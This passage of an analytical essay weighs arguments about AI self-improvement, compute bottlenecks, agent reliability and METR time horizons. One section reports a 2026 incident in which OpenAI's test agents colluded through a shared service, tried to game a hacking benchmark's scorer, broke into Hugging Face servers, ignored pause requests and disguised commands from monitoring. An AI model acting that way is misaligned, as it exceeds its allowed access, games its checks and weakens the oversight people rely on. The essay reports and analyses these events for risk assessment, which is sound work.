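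The philosopher David Thorstad thinks F would fall early. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on growth assumptions that its supporters have not justified. Good ideas usually become harder to find. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of components on a chip at a steady pace for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in hardware has often brought only linear gains in what computers can do. He thinks anyone who predicts that AI will be different needs strong evidence. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained explosive growth a strong assumption.

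The chip industry overcame the growing difficulty of improving chips by adding researchers, and AI could supply research labour much faster than universities can. If the cost of AI work falls fourfold a year, the same budget will buy 16 times as much of it after two years. Thorstad's evidence comes from a period when research labour grew slowly, so it does not rule out a rapid burst of progress. It is better evidence against the idea that such a burst would continue until AI was many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

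### How a shortage of computing could choke progress

AI researchers need computers as well as ideas, because they often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If AI produced a hundred times as many ideas but the company had the same number of chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

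Economists use a standard formula to describe how far one input can replace another. Let L be the amount of research labour, including AI labour, and E the computing available for experiments. Set both at 1 today and give them equal weight:

research progress = (½ × L^r + ½ × E^r)^(1/r)

The number r measures how easily labour can replace computing. When r is well below zero, researchers without computers achieve little, however many there are. When r is above zero, researchers can make up for a lack of computing by thinking harder, for example by designing a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one. The table shows research progress, as a multiple of today's, if computing stays the same.

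| How easily labour replaces computing | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (r = −1) | 2 | 2 |
| Moderately (r close to 0) | 10 | 100 |
| Easily (r = 0.5) | 30 | 2,550 |

In the top row, a hundredfold increase in labour doubles the rate of progress, and a further hundredfold increase adds almost nothing, so this kind of feedback would die out quickly. In the bottom row, the same increases could transform the field within a few years.

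Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to reality in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. One version of their model indicated that labour can easily replace computing. Another, which accounted for frontier experiments getting bigger as models grow, indicated that it can't. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

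Computing could run short in training as well. Some software improvements help only large models, so better software would eventually be of little use without more chips. Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of the work. If two stages of training each use half the computing and AI removes almost all of one stage's share, the total falls by only about half.

A successful AI company can use its profits to buy more chips, which creates another feedback loop, but this loop depends on factories, power stations and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. External limits like those Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise could therefore slow the research meant to remove internal ones.

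### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. They estimate that a model gains one point when its software becomes about 15% more efficient. They assume from past growth rates that 15% more research effort eventually makes software about 15% more efficient. Progress therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

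They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than the model the company released with its first coding agent in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, and a 9% gain compounded over 16 points is roughly a fourfold increase. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

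Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, so the true figure would be even further below the threshold. But the estimate is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful for research, so the most recent points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet sustaining itself, but that the feedback seems to be strengthening and could pass the threshold soon.

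Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025, experts in a small study gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast and the study's could both be right, because an AI might build a successor without making progress three times as fast.

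### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by its own model, Claude. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, doing large parts of it under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

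According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Nobody outside the company did the rating, and a model may judge its own contribution too generously. The index also measures shares of work, not speed. If the tasks that Claude leads had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

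Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress as of September. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, later carried out a more independent study, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to unpublished results and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia* reports that METR estimated progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, although it considered that share very uncertain. More computing did not explain the acceleration.

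The two findings hardly conflict, because 1.9 is just short of a doubling and the interval includes 2. But outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the report, and METR acknowledged that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

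The measured pace of AI progress can depend on which index is used. METR's estimate of 1.9 uses Anthropic's index of test results. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared that index with Epoch AI's for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The model appeared to represent six months of progress in two months by Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on the existing trend by Epoch's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, and Epoch's depends more on mathematics. He gives more weight to Anthropic's because programming and agent skills matter more for AI research.

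Even if AI did double the pace of progress, that would not show that progress can keep accelerating on its own. If AI makes a company permanently twice as fast, a doubling that took 12 months will take six, and so will the next one. For acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling would have to take less time than the last without more chips or staff, and a single estimate can't show whether that will happen.

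The study also found a large gap between how fast people feel they are working and how fast the models improve. In informal polls in October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while overall progress had not quite doubled. The employees may have overestimated, but under the computing formula both figures could be true. With r at −1 and no extra computing, 12 times the labour produces about 1.85 times the progress. The close match is a coincidence, because the formula's equal weights were only illustrative, but it shows how a shortage of computing could offset most of a very large gain in labour.

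Human attention is also running short. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal study Anthropic published in October 2026. By August, employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees, but they spent about 80% of each session waiting for a person to answer. The Russian article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half of the working week. It also notes that the agents' hours measure how long they ran, not how much useful work they did.

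A company could remove this bottleneck by letting agents proceed without asking. That would speed up research but remove people's best chance to notice that something had gone wrong.

### Can AI agents do original research?

Much of the progress so far has come in tasks with a clear measure of success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI receives the data and programs behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. However, reproducing a result is much easier than deciding what to investigate, because someone has already chosen the question and the method and found the answer.

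Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the harder skill. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

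The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers clearly failed, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions much like those the researchers had taken, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When an AI reviewer criticised the work, they added caveats instead of changing the method. None of the dozens of AI reviews recommended acceptance, yet both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

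Two papers are too few to measure how often agents fail, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach. The team included Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already argued that progress in AI would be gradual. But the team reported the failures in detail, released the agents' work on the paper that had since become public, and got similar results when it repeated one experiment with an OpenAI model. The study is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could not take over a research project. Newer models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues were already planning to test some of them.

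These failures are compatible with METR's finding that AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, which lets people choose the questions and recognise dead ends while agents do the engineering. METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions might soon matter more. If judgement remains the weak point, AI could greatly speed up research and still depend on people at every important stage. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers such a future, in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic also considers a future in which progress stalls, which it thinks unlikely, and one in which AI develops its successors by itself.

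Cunningham and colleagues expect any self-sustaining acceleration to begin with narrow abilities, because AI improves fastest at tasks that a computer can check. Programming and mathematics would advance faster than work that requires taste or long experience. Cures would also come more slowly, since a computer can't check whether a drug is safe in people. Hacking is much easier to check, because an attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails. A short burst of progress could therefore make AI far better at hacking before it can run a research project, which would give the people defending those systems less time to prepare.

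## The view that limited AI is dangerous too

Some writers think a limited AI could be both a tool and a threat. They accept much of what sceptics say about limits, including that a system may be good at only one thing, make frequent mistakes and have no aims of its own. But they reject the blocking premise because they think such a system could still do great harm. For example, an AI that could not run a research project could still harm people if it excelled at hacking.

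The simplest reason to think limited AI is dangerous is that a person can supply whatever it lacks. Shermer objected that every doomsday story depends on a long series of conditions. Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean reply that AI already does harm, and that even a completely benign system would be disastrous in the wrong hands. But many machines are disastrous in the wrong hands without being an existential threat. Someone with a lorry, for example, can kill dozens of people. The argument therefore works only if there is reason to think that limited AI could help someone do far more damage.

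### Sotos on people with specialised software

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, divides any threat into two parts in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). A central system makes the decisions, and peripheral systems, such as weapons, laboratories and speech, carry them out in the world. He argues that the damage depends mostly on the peripheral systems. An asteroid can destroy a civilisation with no intelligence at all. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he was able to have about a million people killed in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled a security apparatus.

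Like Sotos, Narayanan and Kapoor think a machine's power comes from outside it, but they find this reassuring because people decide what to connect a machine to, while Sotos finds it alarming because the dangerous equipment already exists and people already control it. He worries most about "savants", his term for software that far exceeds people in only one or a few fields, such as a program that predicts protein shapes. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that a malicious person with a savant could try to make such a plague sooner, and would not need to trick anyone.

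He then calculates how much danger a superintelligence would add. Suppose that N people are able to end civilisation, and that each has the same small probability P of doing so in any year:

chance that civilisation survives y years = (1 − P)^(N × y)

When P is small, this chance falls to one half after about 0.69/(N × P) years. With 3,000 such people and a P of one in a million, civilisation has a median lifetime of 231 years. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years. A superintelligence no more dangerous than one of these people would shorten the median by 28 days in the first case and by less than seven hours in the second.

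A superintelligence might be much more dangerous than one person. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he counts as equivalent to 50,000 of the people in his model. Adding it to the original 3,000 people would cut civilisation's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13. His conclusion that such a machine would be unimportant therefore holds only if tens of thousands of people can already end civilisation, or soon will be able to. As a rough guide to their number, he notes that about 180,000 people published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, the median lifetime would be 3.8 years.

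By the same formula, civilisation would have about a 17% chance of lasting ten years. It has lasted longer than that since 2015, so probably far fewer people have the ability than assumed, or they are far less likely to use it. Sotos calls this part of his paper speculative. The formula is more useful for showing why narrow software matters. Catastrophe becomes more likely as N grows, and N grows whenever a program gives ordinary scientists a skill that only a few experts used to have.

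Sotos also claims that savants must come before superintelligence, since a machine that excels at everything has to excel at biology. This doesn't quite follow, because a machine could acquire many abilities at once, as large language models did. But his practical advice doesn't depend on which comes first. He wants people to protect the peripheral systems, as the United States has done with its nuclear weapons, because that would help against both humans and machines. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for any physical item its plan required, and people could use the delay to stop it.

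### When the useful ability is also the harmful one

Sotos's examples show why it is hard to make AI safe by limiting it and still keep it useful, as the benefits premise requires. He writes that "the rising software tide floats all boats, including the warships." Drug companies use software to predict which molecules will cause dangerous side effects and avoid them, but the same software could help someone choose molecules for those effects. Engineers who want to repair a flaw in a program and burglars who want to exploit it both have to find it first.

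Making a model worse at chemistry or programming would reduce both its danger and its benefit. A company can instead control who uses the ability, for example by giving a model that finds software flaws to the owners of the affected software before anyone else. This external limit lasts only until somebody releases a similar model without restrictions.

Attackers and defenders with the same ability don't necessarily do equally well. In biology, Sotos expects attackers to stay ahead, because medicines, unlike weapons, have to be safe, and because defenders have to prepare for every possible attack while the attacker chooses one. Computer security is less one-sided, because a company that finds a flaw can repair it on millions of machines overnight. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor think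 better agents could plausibly give attackers the advantage, and that the evidence already justifies urgent action. But they also argue that most cybercriminals use simple methods and find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in. A better hacking program would help those criminals only with the easier part of their work.

### When one success is enough

Unreliability protects people only against harms that require reliability. An accountant who gets 3 out of 10 tax returns right will soon be looking for another job. A burglar who gets into 3 out of 10 houses may be doing well. If a system has a 30% chance of success at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give this chance of at least one success:

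1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83, or 83%

Repeated attempts also make a long plan more likely to succeed. A system with a 37% chance of completing a hundred-step plan without error has about a 90% chance of doing so at least once in five independent attempts.

Unreliability can hold back honest uses of AI more than dishonest ones, because a failure can do more harm in an honest use. If a hospital's AI recommends the wrong dose, a patient suffers and the hospital stops using the AI. A criminal whose program fails to guess a password loses almost nothing. The argument that AI's limits would keep it from being a threat depends on unreliability holding back dishonest uses more.

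The 83% figure, however, assumes that nobody notices the failures. Suppose that half of all failed attempts set off an alarm that ends the attack. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of succeeding, a 35% chance of failing and raising the alarm, and a 35% chance of failing unnoticed, which lets the attacker try again. The chance of success before the alarm is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.35), or 46%, even if the attacker is willing to try forever. If 90% of failures set off the alarm, the chance drops to 32%, close to the 30% for a single attempt. Good monitoring can therefore remove nearly all the advantage of repetition without making any single attempt harder.

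High costs also limit how many times someone can try. A program can try thousands of passwords for the price of some electricity, but someone building a missile may not be able to afford a second one.

Failures may also share a cause. Suppose that 3 out of 10 computers have a flaw the attacker can use. Trying five times on the same computer then gives the same 30% chance of breaking in as trying once. Repetition helps most when a system's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, so the incoherence that *The Hot Mess of AI* measured could help an attacker. An attacker can also move on to another computer, unless they have one particular target, such as the controls of a certain power station.

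However, the calculation assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. If attackers learn from their failures and share what they learn, later attempts are more likely to succeed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Impossible tasks and shared learning both played a part. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Some could not be solved honestly because of mistakes in the test. But the agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

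METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately and without internet access made contact through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the others could learn from. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone.

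The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or customer data.

These agents were limited in the ways that sceptics describe. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the text, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR thinks the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers mainly to learn more about the scorer. If so, they acted on a misunderstanding, and would have had less reason to attack if they had understood their situation better.

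They don't seem to have wished anyone harm either. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but continued when another agent wrote "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, while others ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way.

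The incident gives less support to the view that AI has no aims. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and instead collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Nobody had assigned these instrumental goals. They grew out of an assigned task, as the coffee robot's goal of staying switched on does, but by then they had little to do with finishing it.

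METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had over a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although they describe those agents as often unreliable. METR took no payment and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report notes.

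The July attack was one of several such cases, involving more than one company and more than one test. In the AI as Normal Technology essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention loss-of-control incidents at Anthropic, as well as other OpenAI agents that attacked a software repository during testing and tried to upload malicious software. According to *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* in the Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour about two months after the Hugging Face attack became public.

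### Bad engineering or dangerous agents

A defender of the limits view can explain the July attack as bad engineering. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards it uses for customers, and without its systems for monitoring what agents are thinking. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. After the attack, OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

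Ordinary security also helped. Five days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company can shut an attacker out of a server without knowing who it is or what it wants. However, METR found that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, so Hugging Face's defences may not be the only reason the activity wound down.

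Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that even calling the agents "rogue" is a mistake, because it draws attention away from the managers who decided how to run the tests. When they wrote in early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Their complaint fits the view of AI as a tool, since people don't usually blame a tool for what its owner did with it.

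Critics can accept nearly all of this and still worry. OpenAI knows these systems as well as anyone and was testing them because they might be dangerous, yet it failed to confine them. Its agents got past the restrictions by combining previously unknown flaws. If safety depends on permissions and monitoring, companies have to apply them every time, even when they are in a hurry. OpenAI's estimate about its monitoring also deserves some caution, because the company had already used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitoring before making the estimate.

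OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But the company had launched tens of thousands of agents, and any one that found a way in could share it with the others. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training.

In the AI as Normal Technology essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think known methods of control would have prevented the attack, though they expect more capable agents to require better ones. They also think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the behaviour became public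 while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces".

The point about serious harm is fair, since this was a small intrusion compared with the worst that human hackers have done, but the point about hiding is weaker. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, so their clumsiness is little evidence of how well they could have hidden from human investigators.

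### From broken servers to extinction

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or confine an AI system. OpenAI lost control in the sense that it failed to confine its agents for at least eleven days, but it could still stop them. It began stopping the tests on 19 July, the same day an alert led it to investigate. Agents that carried on after their owner had tried to stop them would be much stronger evidence of an existential threat.

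Unreliability that hardly hinders an AI from stealing data could be a serious obstacle to wiping out humanity, because theft takes one success and extinction might take many at once. Suppose a plan requires an AI to disable ten separate systems together, with an independent 30% chance of disabling each. The chance that all ten attempts succeed is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. Even a thousand attempts at the whole plan would raise the chance of succeeding at least once to only about 0.6%.

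This protection is much weaker if the ten systems have the same flaw. If they all run the same software, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the others, and the chance could be close to 30% again. Shared flaws limit what an attacker gains by trying the same target repeatedly, but they make it easier to attack many targets at once. The agents in July also passed their discoveries to one another, so hundreds of them could soon use a method that had worked for one.

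Some weapons also spread after a single success. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, and an infectious disease passes from person to person, so the attacker does not have to succeed separately against each victim. Sotos adds that biotechnology needs no heavy industry, so many individuals may soon be able to use it to engineer plagues. The July attack is good evidence that unreliable agents can break into well-defended computers. It is much weaker evidence that they could cause an extinction, because the agents did not have to overcome people's ability to notice an attack, disconnect machines and repair the damage.

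## Whether the failings of current systems will last

The six-in-a-million chance of disabling ten systems at once was for a machine that succeeds 30% of the time at each. A machine that succeeded 99% of the time at each would succeed at the same plan about nine times in ten. Unreliability is an internal limit, so the protection it offers depends on whether engineers can remove it. LeCun has argued that they can't remove it from today's kind of language model, because of how it produces text.

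### How errors compound

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and it chooses each one from the text so far, including its own earlier output. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises the argument LeCun made about this in 2023. Suppose every token has the same small chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, and one wrong token spoils the answer. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

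(1 − e)^n

The same sum applies to an agent that has to get every step of a long job right.

| Success at each step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails most jobs of 100 steps and practically all jobs of 1,000. But each time the error rate falls tenfold, the agent can do jobs ten times as long with the same overall success. Compounding errors explain why long jobs are hard for AI, but they are no reason to expect the error rate to stay where it is.

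Some failings of current systems may arise because early errors cause later ones. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives a small example. The last digit of 347 × 268 depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so it must be 6. Language models often got the last digit wrong when they wrote out a whole answer, but did better when researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a model may internally detect a mistake in its text and then produce the kind of text that usually follows one.

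*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) puts this into a rough formula, in which c measures how much earlier errors add to the risk of new ones:

chance of failing at step t ≈ chance at the first step × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

If the chance of failing is 1% at the first step and c is 0.02, it is about 7% at step 100. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not estimate c from data. *LongProc* (2025) provides some evidence that errors build up in this way. The researchers asked models to write out long procedures, then used the results at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to predict how the models would do at greater lengths if their error rate stayed constant. Most models did worse than predicted, although Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the prediction on two tasks. That model came out in early 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

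Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training and are unreliable on others. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it answers 1110. A person would understand that the task was to copy and answer 1111.

LeCun's argument predicts slips that could happen anywhere in a long job, while Marcus's predicts that a system will fail completely at some tasks and succeed at others that look no harder. A second attempt won't fix the kind of error Marcus predicts, because the network makes it every time. Running the same task several times can therefore help show which kind of failure is more common.

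### What checking changes

Under LeCun's formula, a job fails at the first mistake. People make mistakes in most long jobs and still finish them, because they notice that a total doesn't match or a program won't run, and fix the mistake. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its steps but checks each step, catches 90% of the errors and redoes those steps correctly. About 0.1% of its steps are then still wrong, so it completes a 100-step job about 90% of the time, instead of 37% without the checks.

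Mathematical versions of the argument tend to rule out self-correction by assumption. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's output is from a correct one and assumes that adding more text can never bring the two closer. If a model writes "The answer is 41. That's wrong, it's 42", the first sentence still counts as an error, though most readers would accept the correction. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) also says that a model cannot take back an early error, but it proposes a training method to overcome the problem, so even on this account the limit may not be permanent.

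*Beyond Exponential Decay* also objects to the assumption that errors are independent. It argues that some tokens matter far more than others, citing a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could make a 1,000-token answer wrong, each with a 1% chance, the answer would be right about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had that chance.

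Checking works less well against the errors that interest Marcus. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are random, the majority answer from three attempts will be right about 90% of the time. But if the model has learned something false, all three attempts will repeat it, and the model will probably rely on it again when checking them. An outside check, such as running a program to see whether it works, doesn't have this weakness.

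Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read through 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that didn't work, while the later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes. But agents still had trouble without clear feedback, or when they had to look for the information they needed.

### How METR measures the length of a task

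Kwa and West's paper introduced METR's time horizon, which has become the most quoted measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people took, and the agent's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent can work, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

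The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of posts on LessWrong, reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR uses 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate, but work such as accounting requires much higher reliability.

A 50% success rate can also mean that an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had a 50% chance of success, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result for only about 3% of tasks. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across METR's data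 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

This fits Marcus's argument better than LeCun's. An agent fails at many tasks because it can't do them, and it would still have failed with a shorter or luckier attempt. Agents can therefore improve by learning new kinds of task as well as by making fewer slips.

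### Ord's half-life and its corrections

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that a very simple rule fits much of METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

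chance of success = 0.5^(length of task ÷ 50% horizon)

If an agent's risk of failure is constant throughout a task, and its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is one hour, it would have a 25% chance at a two-hour task and about a 6% chance at a four-hour one. Three tasks in a row that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed about 51% of the time, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. By the same reasoning, the 90% horizon is about one-seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do tasks of only about 14 minutes with 99% reliability. If horizons doubled every seven months, the pace METR had measured by early 2025, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

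The measured 80% horizons turned out to be shorter than the rule predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's rule | 80% horizon as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts that the chance of failure probably falls as a task continues. Hamilton's curve adds one number, k:

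chance of success = 0.5^((length of task ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original rule. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, agents do better on very long tasks than Ord's original rule predicts, and worse on short ones. The 99% horizon of the agent in the example would shrink from 14 minutes to less than one minute. But METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

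METR does not publish the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with 99% reliability, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Also, if one task in every hundred were faulty, a perfect agent would appear only 99% reliable.

Zhao disputes the new conclusion too. If one group of tasks has a constant 1% chance of failure per minute and another has a constant 10% chance, nearly all the successes on long tasks will come from the first group. When the two groups are plotted together, the risk per minute will seem to fall as tasks go on, even though it stays the same in each group. METR's tasks surely differ in difficulty, so its curve can't show whether the risk changes during a task.

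Zhao looks at repeated attempts instead. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, succeeding at a task twice would be as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. Models usually succeeded at both attempts more often than they succeeded once at a task twice as long. For the five leading models in METR's older data, this suggests that the risk rises during a task, perhaps because earlier errors make later ones more likely. It could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Zhao, who had AI assistants do much of the mathematics, stresses that the data cannot verify the assumptions behind the result. In METR's newer data, the result disappears when only tasks that people were timed completing are counted.

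### Whether reliability has risen with capability

Two agents with the same METR horizon can be very different to work with. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser and five colleagues at Princeton, including Kapoor and Narayanan, borrow ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure the difference. They use twelve measures under four headings.

| Heading | What it asks | How the team tested it |
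|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Can it cope with small changes? | Reworded instructions, faulty tools, new data formats |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Another language model looks for broken rules |

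The study was first released in February 2026. Its later version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo, from early 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models did 165 general tasks that required web searches and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline, such as issuing refunds. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but the study left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

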